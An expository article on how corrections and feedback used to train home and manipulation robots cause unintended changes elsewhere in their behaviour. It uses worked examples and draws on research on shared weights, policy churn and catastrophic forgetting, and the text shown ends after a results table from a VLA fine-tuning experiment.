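# Unintended side effects of training robots from human feedback

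## What an update from feedback changes, and what counts as a side effect

A robot that learns can continue to do so after it leaves the laboratory. When a person corrects something it does, a training program adjusts the robot's software so that it acts differently next time. The adjustment may well fix the fault, but it can also change things the person never mentioned, such as the robot's speed, path, grip, or ability to do a task it could do before.

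A hypothetical home robot carries cups and laundry between rooms. It passes a shelf of glassware at full speed, and its owner tells it to slow down there. After the next round of training, it moves slowly past the shelf, as she asked, but also across the open floor of the living room, where she had no complaint. This example illustrates most of the distinctions that matter.

### Policies, rewards and fine-tuning

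The robot's *policy*, the function that picks an action in each situation, chooses its speed. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a very long formula whose adjustable numbers (its weights) turn sensor readings into commands for wheels or joints. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), a simulation study of robots that several people correct in turn, uses a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units. Vision-language-action models, or VLAs, are far larger. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and directly produces control commands. This excludes models that only choose from a set of ready-made skills. One VLA can perform many tasks. RT-1, an early example from Google, learned from 130,000 recorded episodes of 700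 tasks. In such a network, the same weights produce both "slow past the shelf" and "brisk across the floor", so the two are not separate settings.

Few people train a VLA from scratch. Most *fine-tune* an existing one, meaning they train it further on a smaller set of examples from their own task. In many systems, a user's correction triggers a little more fine-tuning.

Other systems put a *reward* between the person and the policy. A reward is a score for behaviour, and a planner or learning algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well. The simplest reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measured aspects of the motion such as speed or distance to an obstacle. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) writes this as R = θ · Φ(ξ), where ξ is the motion, Φ(ξ) lists each feature's total over the whole motion, and θ holds one weight per feature. A strongly negative weight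 on speed near the shelf makes the robot move slowly there. To avoid choosing features by hand, designers can train a neural network, called a *reward model*, to give the score.

### What each form of feedback records

A *correction* is human input meant to change one aspect of what the robot does. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, sorts the signals people use to teach robots into demonstrations, corrections, evaluations and rankings, with natural language able to serve as several of them. For side effects, the type of signal matters less than what the computer stores and which numbers training then changes.

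In a *takeover correction*, the owner takes the controls and drives the robot slowly past the shelf. In the simulations of Pathak and Krishna, the computer stores pairs of a state and the action the person took in it. After ten attempts at the task, it fine-tunes the policy for 200 steps. Half of each training batch comes from the new corrections, a quarter from the corrections of earlier sessions (the *replay buffer*) and a quarter from the original demonstrations. A stored pair contains something like a position and a low speed, but not the person's reason for driving slowly there.

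Systems on physical robots differ in how much other data they keep, so the same session with the same person can produce quite different training data. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDE, a system for two-armed robots that records every executed action and labels it as the human's or the policy's. It trains on balanced amounts of both, so it also learns from stretches in which the operator only watched. The labels don't rate an action's quality, but TIDE discards every episode that the operator has not confirmed as a success. It also resamples recorded motions at different speeds to make scarce data go further. This is sensible for folding towels, but it would probably obscure what the owner of the shelf robot is trying to teach. *DexHiL* (2026), a method for fine-tuning VLAs on dexterous tasks, keeps less of a trial with takeovers, using only the stretch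 from the last takeover to the end of the task.

Sometimes the person only leans on the robot without taking over. This is a *partial correction*, and the recorded action is a blend. Pathak and Krishna model it as

a = (1 − α) · a(robot) + α · a(person),

where α is how far the person moves the action toward their own choice. Suppose the robot is doing 1.0 metres per second, the owner wants 0.2, and α is 0.3. The computer stores 0.76, a speed that nobody wanted. Most of that number is the robot's own habit, including whatever earlier users taught it.

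A push can also update the reward instead of the policy's weights. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat a push as evidence about the person's objective, which the robot cannot observe directly. In the version that Abi Nader and colleagues give, the program subtracts the features of the planned motion from those of the motion after the push, scales the difference, and adds it to the reward's weights. Suppose the reward has one feature for speed over the whole trip and another for speed within a metre of the shelf. Slowing the robot at the shelf lowers the second a lot and the first a little, so both weights drop and the robot becomes a bit slower everywhere. If the reward has no shelf feature, the whole correction goes into the weight for overall speed. Losey and colleagues use "unintended learning" for what the robot learns that the person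 did not mean to teach, and design their method to reduce it.

Giving a *preference* is less work for the owner, who only watches two motions and picks one. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, point out that this choice carries at most one bit of information. A common way to use the bit is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a person prefers motion A to motion B at exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)), where r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts r to make the observed choices likely, and the policy changes only afterwards, when a second round of training pushes it toward higher scores. If the slower motion also took a wider curve and held the cup more upright, the owner's choice doesn't show which of these differences mattered to her.

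Speech carries more information, but there is less agreement about how to use it. Yang and colleagues show a person a single motion and turn a remark such as "the robot should move faster" into a preference for an imagined motion that is better in that respect. Because the person chose that remark, the training also assumes that moving faster matters more to them than other improvements they could have asked for. It therefore treats their silence about the path and the grip as evidence that improving those matters less.

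*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) splits the policy into a high-level network that issues short verbal commands and a low-level network that turns them into movement. When a person speaks, the computer stores their words with the recent camera images, and later uses them to fine-tune only the high-level network. On the shelf robot, this would change when the "slow down" command is issued but not how the wheels carry it out, so the robot could still slow down in the middle of the living room. Speech can also change the list of features used in the reward. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model uses spoken corrections to add missing features, widen ones that are too specific and mask irrelevant ones. The robot then fits its reward to demonstrations using the edited list.

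### When a change is a side effect

An *update* is the change that training makes to the policy or its reward after feedback. A *side effect of an update*, or spillover, is a change in behaviour that the person giving feedback did not ask for. To find side effects, one would in principle list every situation in which the old and new policies act differently, then remove those the request covered. The remaining differences are side effects, provided they are not due to chance.

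Many of the remaining changes may be welcome. For example, the robot now also slows down beside a glass cabinet in the hall, although nobody mentioned the cabinet. This kind of generalisation is the reason for training a policy at all, since a robot that needed a separate correction for every piece of furniture would be close to useless. Other changes make no difference to anyone, such as a path across the carpet that runs ten centimetres further left. Harmful changes are *regressions*, meaning things the robot did acceptably before the update and no longer does. The slow crossing of the living room is one. A worse one would be if the robot could no longer get over a door sill that it used to clear with a little momentum.

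An update can be an improvement on balance and still contain a regression. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) compares the old and new policies by the total reward each can expect under the user's own preferences. By that measure, a new policy that spares the glasses but wastes ten minutes a day might well score higher than the old one. Success rates hide regressions in the same way. Shi and colleagues report that success on long manipulation tasks rose from 15% to 45% after they trained the high-level network on spoken corrections. Even with that gain, some attempts could fail that would have succeeded before.

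Wanted generalisation is harder to tell from regression than the shelf case suggests, because the difference depends on why the owner wanted the robot slower. If she feared for the glasses, slowing down in the rest of the living room is a regression. If she has a toddler and the shelf is merely where she first noticed the speed, she wants the robot to be slow on the open floor too. Her words could be the same in both cases, and so could the stored states and speeds. Abi Nader and colleagues give a similar example from driving, in which a person who slows the car near a construction zone may care about safety in general, care about the workers, or think there is a speed limit.

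Their remedy is to have a language model read what the person says during the push, and to hold the weights of unmentioned features nearly fixed. They assume that someone who says "slow down near schools" has accepted the current lane and route. In simulated driving and manipulation, this method cut the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with learning from pushes alone and with simpler ways of combining the two signals. The assumption is a good guess, but it can be wrong. Someone who says nothing about the route may approve of it, or may not have looked. As Baraka and colleagues note, a correction requires the teacher to identify and articulate the error accurately, and even then it may give an incomplete picture of the behaviour they want. So comparing two policies can show that the robot's behaviour has changed, but only the person can decide whether the change is a regression,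 and two people in a shared home may disagree.

### The older meaning: broken vases

In AI safety, "negative side effects" usually refers to effects of an agent's actions, not of its training. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) defines them as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. In one of its examples, an autonomous car drives through a puddle at speed and soaks pedestrians because its model includes no penalty for splashing anyone. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes the standard indoor example, in which a robot takes the shortest way to its goal and breaks a vase because its reward omits vases.

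There, the side effect is what the robot's action does to its surroundings, and the policy can stay the same throughout. In the shelf case, the training step causes the side effect, which is a change in the policy. Nothing has to break, and the change may even be welcome.

Repairing the first kind of side effect can cause the second, since the usual repair is an update. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that redesigning a reward may degrade the robot's assigned task or introduce new risks, and so requires exhaustive evaluation before the robot goes back to work. Where safety is not at stake, they suggest leaving the task reward alone and adding a penalty for the unwanted effect. Anand and Saisubramanian's method learns such a penalty from several forms of feedback. When a person interrupts the robot and supplies an acceptable action, the program marks every other action in that state as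 unacceptable, and a classifier then extends the labels to states in which nobody gave feedback. An owner who slows the robot at the shelf therefore also rules out steering around it, even though she might have liked that just as well.

### The loop, and what it takes for granted

Correction is usually a repeated process in which the person observes, corrects, waits for the update and observes again. Solomon and colleagues add a step in which the user sees the old and new policies side by side and can refuse the new one, though the loop does not always include this step. Gu and colleagues' system publishes new weights after every five successful episodes and loads them between episodes, so the operator works with a slightly different policy several times in a session. *DexHiL* starts each round of training from the previous round's weights, so any side effect of one update is part of the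 starting point for the next.

All this assumes that behaviour that was right stays right. But people comment on what is wrong now, and they comment less as the robot improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested how far feedback depends on what the learner was already doing. Online workers trained a virtual dog by rating each step from −50 to 50. In the last of three rounds, every dog took the same route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary. Workers rated the first step of this route 9.8 on average if their dog had behaved badly until then, −18.3 if it had taken this route all along, and −10.8 if it had done better before. The ratings partly reflected how the dog's behaviour had changed. This is an efficient way to teach, but it provides little feedback to maintain good behaviour once that behaviour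 has become normal.

MacGlashan and colleagues also show the assumption failing on a physical robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot. They trained it with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats each rating as a sample of how good an action is. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay put when it saw a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it one reward for staying, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it pulled the estimate for staying below the estimate for driving. Their own algorithm, COACH, avoids this fault because any reward for an action strengthens that action. They built the scenario to expose the problem, and one of them did the training, so the result doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice. But TAMER also tended to lose learned behaviour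 in the ordinary training runs, and the trainer had to repeat old feedback after teaching something new.

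## Why a correction spreads: the theory

A correction can spread in at least four ways. The weights that produce the corrected action also produce other actions. The correction usually contains more than the person meant. A planner that receives one new reward weight rebalances the whole motion. And a robot that acts differently ends up in different situations, some of which its training never covered. Several of these can happen in a single update, but they have different causes, so a fix for one may not fix the others.

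### Shared weights

A simple policy for the home robot computes its speed as v = θ · x, where θ holds two weights and x describes the robot's surroundings. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are made up.) The first entry of x is always 1. The second measures clutter: 1 beside the shelf of glassware, 0.9 beside the glass cabinet in the hall, 0 on the open floor and −1 in a bare corridor. With θ = (0.3, 0.1), the robot drives at 0.3 metres per second across the open floor. It drives fastest past the shelf, at 0.4 metres per second, although its owner wants it to go slowest there.

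She asks for 0.2 at the shelf. Training reduces half the squared error, ½(v − 0.2)², by moving the weights a step against its gradient. The gradient lists how fast this quantity grows with each weight. Here it is (0.4 − 0.2) × (1, 1) = (0.2, 0.2), so a step size of 0.5 subtracts (0.1, 0.1) from the weights and leaves θ = (0.2, 0).

| Place | x | Inner product with the shelf's x | Speed before | Speed after |
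|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Glass cabinet | (1, 0.9) | 1.9 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Open floor | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Bare corridor | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

An inner product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The step moved θ by −0.1 times the shelf's x, so the speed in any other place changes by −0.1 times that place's inner product with the shelf. The corridor's inner product with the shelf is zero, so the speed there stays the same. A negative inner product makes the robot faster. For example, at (1, −2) the speed rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The change depends on how similar the places' features are, not on how far apart they are in the room. After one correction the robot drives at 0.2 in all these places, so it no longer adjusts its speed to the place, though its earlier adjustments were in the wrong direction.

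A neural network has no fixed x to multiply, but the gradient of its output takes the same role. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, derive the general form for value estimates, and it holds for any output f that training pulls toward a target at situation s:

change in f(s′) ≈ α · k(s′, s) · (target − f(s)), with k(s′, s) = ∇f(s′) · ∇f(s).

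Here α is the step size and ∇f(s) lists how strongly each weight affects the output at s. Researchers call k the neural tangent kernel. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny change in the weights. For a linear model like the speed example, ∇f(s) is x. Achiam and colleagues show that in this case the formula is exact and the kernel never changes.

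In a deep network, this first-order formula is only an approximation, because it drops the remainder of a Taylor expansion, which grows with the square of the step. When the learning rate is too high, the remainder dominates and the outputs no longer move in the direction that would reduce the error. The kernel also changes during training because it depends on the current weights. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) proves that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers, but a robot's network has layers of finite width. Even in that limit, the order of the training batches affects the final output. A real update is also rarely a single step, and a replay buffer adds older examples that change the same weights.

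How much this matters probably depends on the kind of training. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, considers the remainder negligible for language models because developers fine-tune them with small learning rates and often cap the size of the gradient. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a finding by Ren and Sutherland that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable while a language model is fine-tuned. The formula seems less reliable for reinforcement learning from scratch. In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), algorithms that optimised for aligned gradients reduced interference less well than algorithms that directly reduced the measured effect of updates. Direct measurement also takes less computation, since it needs no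 gradients. So the formula helps explain why an update spreads and roughly where to, but comparing outputs before and after is a better way to find out how far a particular update spread.

Tomihari's measurements suggest that most inner products in a trained network are far enough from zero for this spread to matter, at least in language models. The measurements use cosine similarity, which rescales the inner product so that 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity between the internal features of distinct samples was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, and even the least similar pairs were above zero. Tomihari splits the kernel into a part that comes from these features and a part that comes from how the rest of the network can change them. When no two feature vectors point in opposing directions, the first part favours the rewarded word over all others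 in every context, including unrelated ones. A robot policy that chooses among discrete actions through the same kind of final layer would have the same problem. A reward for "slow" at the shelf would push "slow" up everywhere, and only the second part of the kernel could limit this effect. The similarity values may well be different in robots, whose inputs are not text.

### Corrections that contain more than the person meant

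Giving every situation its own weights would stop this kind of spread, but some side effects would remain, because their cause is in the data. With the linear reward θ · Φ(ξ), the update that Losey and colleagues make after a push changes all the weights at once:

θ(new) = θ + α(Φ(corrected path) − Φ(robot's path)).

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee too high, and a person pushes it down toward the table. The corrected path scores 0.5 higher on closeness to the table. It also scores 0.2 higher on cup tilt, because it is hard to push a jointed arm down without turning its hand. With α = 1 and both weights starting at zero, the new weights are 0.5 and 0.2. The reward now favours a tilted cup, although the person never wanted the tilt and may not have noticed it.

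The rule follows from the reasonable assumption that the person's path is better than the robot's by the person's own standards. Losey and colleagues look for the weights that separate the two paths' scores as widely as possible without moving too far from the old weights. Any feature that differs between the paths helps to separate the scores, so the rule counts every difference as evidence of what the person wants, even the accidental ones.

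The person also supplies only a force at one moment. The program constructs the rest of the corrected path by bending the planned path around the pushed point, keeping both ends fixed and moving the neighbouring points along with it. Some of the difference in features therefore comes from the program's guess. If the bent stretch passes over a laptop that the person's hand never went near, the program changes the reward to favour passing over laptops more.

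More corrections help if their accidental effects cancel out. When one push tilts the cup forward and the next tilts it back by as much, the tilt weight stays near zero while the table weight grows. But if the arm's joints turn the cup the same way every time, both weights grow together and the tilt weight's relative size stays at two-fifths. In simulations by Losey and colleagues, a simulated person who corrected perfectly taught the robot only to stay near the table. Another made noisy pushes that tended to pull the arm toward their own body, so the robot also learned to come closer to the person, who then had to use later corrections to undo this. Updating only the feature that changed most would keep the robot from learning the tilt here, but it would also keep it from learning a second change that the person intended.

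Takeover corrections are also ambiguous, even without a reward. The policy may learn from them either "slow near glass" or "slow in this room", depending largely on the inner products from the speed example.

### One new weight, a new plan

Even if a correction changes exactly one reward weight by the right amount, the motion can still change in other respects, because a change in one weight can alter every trade-off the planner makes. The robot in Losey and colleagues' study replans the whole path from start to goal after every update.

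Suppose the arm is carrying its cup over a laptop, and a person teaches it to keep clear. The weight on avoiding the laptop goes up, and the best path now detours around it, growing from 1.0 to 1.3 metres. The planner still allows 5 seconds for the motion, so the mean speed rises from 0.20 to 0.26 metres per second, although no weight on speed changed. At the new speed, the cup has 69% more kinetic energy. A fixed duration is a reasonable assumption, since Losey and colleagues also plan over a set number of time steps, and the motions in their first user study lasted 15 seconds.

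They have an expression for this effect, although they introduce it for another purpose:

J(i) = ∂Φ(best path) / ∂θ(i).

J describes how each feature of the best path changes when the weight of feature i changes. The change in feature i itself is the purpose of the correction, and the changes in other features are side effects. Since J is hard to compute while a person is pushing the arm, changing a weight is assumed to change mainly its own feature. This should be fine when the features can vary independently, but they can't when the duration is fixed, because a longer path then requires faster movement.

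When the planner has to choose between distinct routes, the size of an update to the reward is also a poor guide to the size of the change in behaviour, and a derivative can be badly misleading because it implies that small updates have small effects. Let the reward be −w × (closeness to the laptop) − (length in metres). The direct route has closeness 0.5 and length 1.0, while the detour has closeness 0 and length 1.3. The direct route wins as long as 0.5w is less than 0.3, or w is less than 0.6. A series of pushes could raise w from 0.1 to 0.55 with no visible result, and the next one, to 0.65, would send the arm around the laptop with all the extra speed. The person would naturally blame the last push, although the earlier ones caused most of the increase in w.

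When a learned policy replaces the planner, the same rebalancing happens more slowly and through shared weights, so both kinds of spillover can occur in the same update.

### New actions lead to new situations

A robot's actions partly determine its next inputs, whereas an image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't change which photograph it sees next. After the correction, the home robot leaves the shelf at 0.2 metres per second instead of 0.4 and rolls toward the door sill. It reached the sill at 0.4 in all its training runs, so it has to extrapolate how to act when it arrives slowly, and it may well get stuck.

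The update need not have changed how the policy behaves at the sill. Given the same slow approach, the old policy might have chosen the same action and got stuck too, but it never approached slowly. Comparing the two policies one situation at a time would then show no difference at the sill, even though the trip now fails there.

Small changes also add up over a long task. Suppose an update changes one action in a hundred, at random, and a trip takes 100 steps. Then about 63% of trips contain at least one changed action (1 − 0.99^100). Most of these changes would be harmless, but each could take the robot somewhere new.

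With several users, the loop also affects the training data. Pathak and Krishna tried to remove one user's influence from a policy that other users had continued to correct. Even perfect labels for the stored situations did not bring the policy's actions closer to those of a robot that the removed user had never corrected. That user had changed which situations the others saw, and the log has no corrections for situations the robot never reached.

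### Errors that pass between values and policy

Reinforcement learning adds another loop, inside the training itself. Many of its algorithms train a second network beside the policy. This network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Nobody knows the true totals, so training pulls Q(s, a) toward a target built from its own next estimate:

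target = r + γ · Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The gap between the target and the current estimate is the temporal-difference error, δ. The policy then moves toward actions with higher Q. This loop doesn't occur in a robot that only imitates recorded corrections, because such a robot has no Q, but it may well occur in one that trains against a reward.

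Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give a formal account of how errors travel around it. They use *churn* for changes in a network's output on inputs outside the training batch, and they track it in both networks. When training updates the networks on a state s and action a, the outputs at another state s̄ and action ā change by approximately

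value churn: k(s̄, ā; s, a) · δ(s, a)

policy churn: k(s̄; s) · ∇ₐQ(s, a).

These are the same inner products as in the speed example, but each network has its own kernel. In the value network, the temporal-difference error replaces the speed error. In the policy network, the slope of Q with respect to the action replaces it, because training shifts the policy's actions in the direction that increases Q.

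Each kind of churn then disturbs the other network. Value churn usually changes the estimates for some actions in a state more than others, which changes the slope that the policy follows. An equal change to all of them would not affect the policy. Suppose that on the open floor Q is 1.00 for driving briskly and 0.98 for driving slowly, and an update made for the shelf lowers the first by 0.03. A robot that picks the highest value now drives slowly across the floor, though no training example concerned the floor. Policy churn changes which action the policy would take in s̄, and therefore the state's value under the policy. That value shifts by approximately the slope of Q multiplied by the change in action.

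The next update starts from these altered networks. Its target uses the estimated value of the action the policy now prefers in the next state, and both the estimate and the preferred action may have churned. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.03 in that estimate shifts the target by 0.027, and training pulls the network toward the incorrect target. The gradients have also changed, because they depend on the weights. Tang and Berseth write out the difference between this update and one without churn, and every term in that difference contains a churn or one of its consequences. The biased update causes new churn, which biases the update after it.

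Tang and Berseth conclude that churn and bias accumulate and can amplify each other. Their derivation doesn't establish that the errors must grow, because it covers two consecutive updates and keeps mostly first-order terms. They leave a theory under concrete assumptions to later work. Some churn may even help. In their experiments, policy churn on the whole moved the policy toward actions with higher Q-values in states that the batch didn't contain. This is an improvement if Q is right, but they warn that it could be an illusion, because Q churns too. Some algorithms also prevent policy churn from affecting the value targets. Implicit Q-learning does this by training its value networks only on recorded actions, although both networks still churn.

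Their analysis also casts doubt on a common safeguard. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm, discourages large changes to the policy between rounds of data collection. It compares each action's new probability with the old one and removes the incentive to push their ratio beyond a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. But it only checks the states in the current batch. Suppose an earlier batch raised the ratio in some state to 1.15, and an update on other states then multiplies it by 1.1. The ratio is now 1.265, which is outside the range, but PPO does not correct it. A developer who relies on this limit therefore has no guarantee that updates will stay small in situations where nobody gave feedback, which are the situations that matter for side effects.

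Whether the loop can run away is an older question. Achiam and colleagues write the whole update as

Q(new) ≈ Q + α · K · D · (targets − Q),

where K contains the kernel for every pair of state-action pairs and D states how often each pair occurs in the data. In the worst case, training raises Q for actions that are missing from the data, simply because their gradients resemble those of actions that are present. These inflated values then enter the targets for other states, whose estimates rise and inflate the missing ones further. Achiam and colleagues also give a condition that rules this out for a linear model. For γ = 0.99 and evenly spread data, it requires each pair's couplings to all the others, added together, to be at most about 1/199 of its coupling to itself. Hardly any useful model would meet this. They call the condition "extremely restrictive" and accept that it may not explain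 why linear methods often work without meeting it. So it shows how little theory can promise here, and doesn't predict that training will usually fail.

More experience doesn't always correct the errors that remain in Q. Robohub's *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020) explains that it does in one-step problems, where the observed reward is itself the target. If Q overrates an action, the robot tries it, gets less reward than expected, and lowers the estimate. In longer tasks the target includes the estimate for the next state, and if that is wrong, repeating the current step doesn't help, however often the robot does it. The post's example is a small tree of seven states with two actions in each. The values at the ends of the tree have to be right before any others can be, but the robot visits the ends least often, and because the states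 share weights, updates to other states keep making the end values wrong again. A household robot whose side effect appears in the last step of a long task would be in a similar position, so practice would not necessarily remove the side effect.

### The same coupling lets a correction generalise

Corrections would not spread between places if the robot did not use shared weights. It could instead store its speed in a table with a separate entry for each ten-centimetre square of floor, or 10,000 entries for a home of ten by ten metres. Correcting the squares beside the shelf would not change its speed in the living room, but the robot would also stay at 0.39 beside the glass cabinet until someone corrected it there. A table does not work at all with camera images as input, because the robot practically never sees exactly the same image twice.

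*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) states that good performance in large observation spaces requires some generalisation between states. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) notes that less generalisation helps the value estimates converge but removes much of the reason for using a deep network. In simulations by Losey and colleagues, one robot only bent its path where the person pushed it, while another updated its reward and planned again. The second learned to avoid a laptop on its own after four corrections, and the first needed more. Similarly, a robot that has learned to stay close to one table will also stay close to the next.

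Low interference is not a reliable sign of good training, because an update that barely spreads may just mean that the network has memorised its examples. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) measured interference as the inner product of two gradients. They found that temporal-difference learning easily settles on weights with little interference that also generalise poorly, while the effect seems to be reversed in supervised learning.

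More selective remedies keep some of the coupling. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) proposes training a network so that examples share weights where their gradients agree and use separate weights where the gradients conflict. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) instead restricts the update itself. A small step −ηu changes the loss on an old task by about −η g · u, where g is the gradient of that loss. Removing every component of the step that lies along a stored g makes this change zero to first order. This protects only tasks with stored gradients, and second-order changes remain.

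Those second-order changes matter most for behaviour that was already right. If 0.3 was the correct speed on the open floor, the loss there was zero before the correction, and so was its gradient. The method would have nothing to remove, so the speed would still fall to 0.2 and the loss would rise by ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, all of it second-order. Storing the gradient of the speed instead of the gradient of the loss would avoid this.

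Suppose the training does keep the speed on the open floor at 0.3, or the owner mentions that 0.3 was fine there. Only θ = (0.3, −0.1) gives 0.2 at the shelf and 0.3 on the floor. The speed at the cabinet becomes 0.21, so the useful generalisation is kept. But in the corridor, where the original correction had no effect, the speed doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. With two weights, fixing the speed in two places determines it everywhere else. Real networks have far more weights and so more freedom, but a home also contains more situations than anyone will think to mention.

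The owner would probably make the two requests separately, correcting the speed at the shelf first and the slow crossing of the living room when she notices it a day later. Restoring the floor speed to 0.3 gives θ = (0.3, 0), which also raises the shelf speed to 0.3 and undoes half of her first correction. If she keeps alternating, each pair of corrections halves the remaining error at the shelf, while the corridor speed climbs from 0.2 to 0.3, then 0.35, then 0.375. She won't see that increase unless she follows the robot into the corridor, because the behavior she sees elsewhere is slowly improving.

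## Experiments on learning algorithms: how much else one update changes

The theory explains why an update changes other behaviors, but not how much it usually changes them. Researchers can measure this without a person giving feedback, by training a policy on known data and comparing its behavior before and after. In early work, researchers counted the changes after a single training step in agents that play video games. In 2026, several groups trained vision-language-action models (VLAs) for much longer and tested which tasks the simulated robots could still do.

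### Policy churn in Atari agents

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how many of an agent's choices change in one training step. Their agents played Atari games by estimating Q for every available action and taking the action with the highest estimate. For a state s, they define the change between the old policy π and the new policy π′ as

W(s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a|s) − π′(a|s)|,

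where π(a|s) is the probability of action a. W is the share of probability that moves from some actions to others. An agent that always takes its top action gives that action a probability of 1, so W(s) is 1 if the top action changes and 0 if it doesn't. The average of W over many states is then the fraction of states in which the agent would now act differently.

The measurement takes little extra work because these agents already keep two copies of their value network. Training changes one copy at every step, while the other stays fixed for many steps to provide stable targets. When the fixed copy was exactly one update behind, the researchers compared the two copies' top actions in states from the replay buffer. They tested two agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, which differ in network, optimiser and batch size, on 15 games. A single update changed the top action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN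 and about 6% for R2D2. A DoubleDQN update uses only 32 recorded transitions, so almost all of the changes must have been in states outside that batch.

When Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes for the top action to change in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. The measured answer is about one. The changes also continued after the agents had stopped improving. Late in training on Pong, when play was arguably optimal and the score was flat, each update still changed the top action in roughly 5% of states, so many of these changes, perhaps most, were not improvements.

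Churn stayed high when the agent trained on a fixed set of data, and also when the rewards it went on to collect replaced the moving targets. So the loop between values and policy is not necessary for churn, though it may make the consequences worse. Churn fell sharply when a linear model replaced the deep network. It also fell with an algorithm that widens the gap between the best and second-best estimates, which suggests that many of the changes happen where two actions have nearly equal estimates.

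For this reason, the 10% figure probably doesn't carry over to most robots. When two estimates are almost equal, a tiny change in the weights can switch a joystick from left to right. If a policy outputs a speed directly, the same change would alter that speed only slightly. Training by imitation may also produce less churn. In one experiment, a network learning to recognise handwritten digits changed its label for the average image only about ten times during training, although Schaul and colleagues admit that this is not a like-for-like comparison.

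They also claim that churn is useful, because an agent has to try different actions to discover better ones. Researchers usually make the agent act at random in a small share of steps, here 1%. When they removed this randomness, the agents still learned well in many games. In another version, the agent chose its actions with the fixed copy, which changed only every 120,000 frames, so churn hardly affected its play. That sometimes lowered the score, and when they also removed the randomness, performance collapsed in most games. These tests support the claim fairly well, but exploration needs far less churn than the agents produced, since an acting copy that changed about once per 1,000 updates gave most of the benefit. The benefit is doubtful in a home, because the owner of the shelf robot didn't ask it to try new ways of crossing the living room.

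### Penalising changes elsewhere

If most churn is unnecessary, training could try to prevent it, as Tang and Berseth do with a method called CHAIN. At each step, CHAIN draws a reference batch of data, separate from the one used for learning, and minimises the change in the network's outputs on that batch together with the usual objective. For the shelf robot, it would lower the speed at the shelf while penalising changes of speed in a random sample of other places.

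Tang and Berseth tested the method on simplified Atari games, simulated walking bodies and fixed sets of recorded data. They report that it reduced churn and either sped up learning or improved final performance, with a significant benefit for wider and deeper networks. This is largely compatible with the claim that churn helps exploration, since a small amount was enough for that.

CHAIN applies the same penalty to every change on the reference batch, whether the change is useful or not. If the home robot started to slow down beside the glass cabinet, the penalty would be the same as for slowing down on the open floor. The researchers judged the method by the agent's reward. Their results suggest that churn hinders learning on balance, but they don't show whether the remaining changes would have bothered anyone.

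### A VLA that trained only on recoveries

Churn describes a single step, but fine-tuning after a correction takes hundreds or thousands of steps. If the changes accumulate, the network can lose whole abilities, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) tested for this in *RECALL*, under conditions that resemble takeover corrections.

They started with a VLA called π0-FAST and ten long manipulation tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for robot arms, such as turning on a stove and putting a coffee pot on it. The policy succeeded in 59.8% of 500 attempts, 50 per task. A separate program, INSIGHT, then monitored the policy's uncertainty about its actions and flagged moments when the robot probably needed help. The researchers reset the simulator to the first flagged moment in an attempt and recorded an expert finishing the task from there.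 They collected these recoveries for the five tasks on which the policy did badly, and used the other five to check what the policy retained.

The results below are success rates in per cent, at the best checkpoint of each training run. (A checkpoint is a saved version of the policy.)

| Training data | Scaling | All ten tasks | Five corrected tasks | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | Original | 59.8 | 32.0 | 87.6 |
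| Recoveries only | Original | 28.4 | 0.4 | 56.4 |
| Recoveries only | Recomputed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recoveries and all old data | Original | 61.6 | 34.4 | 88.8 |
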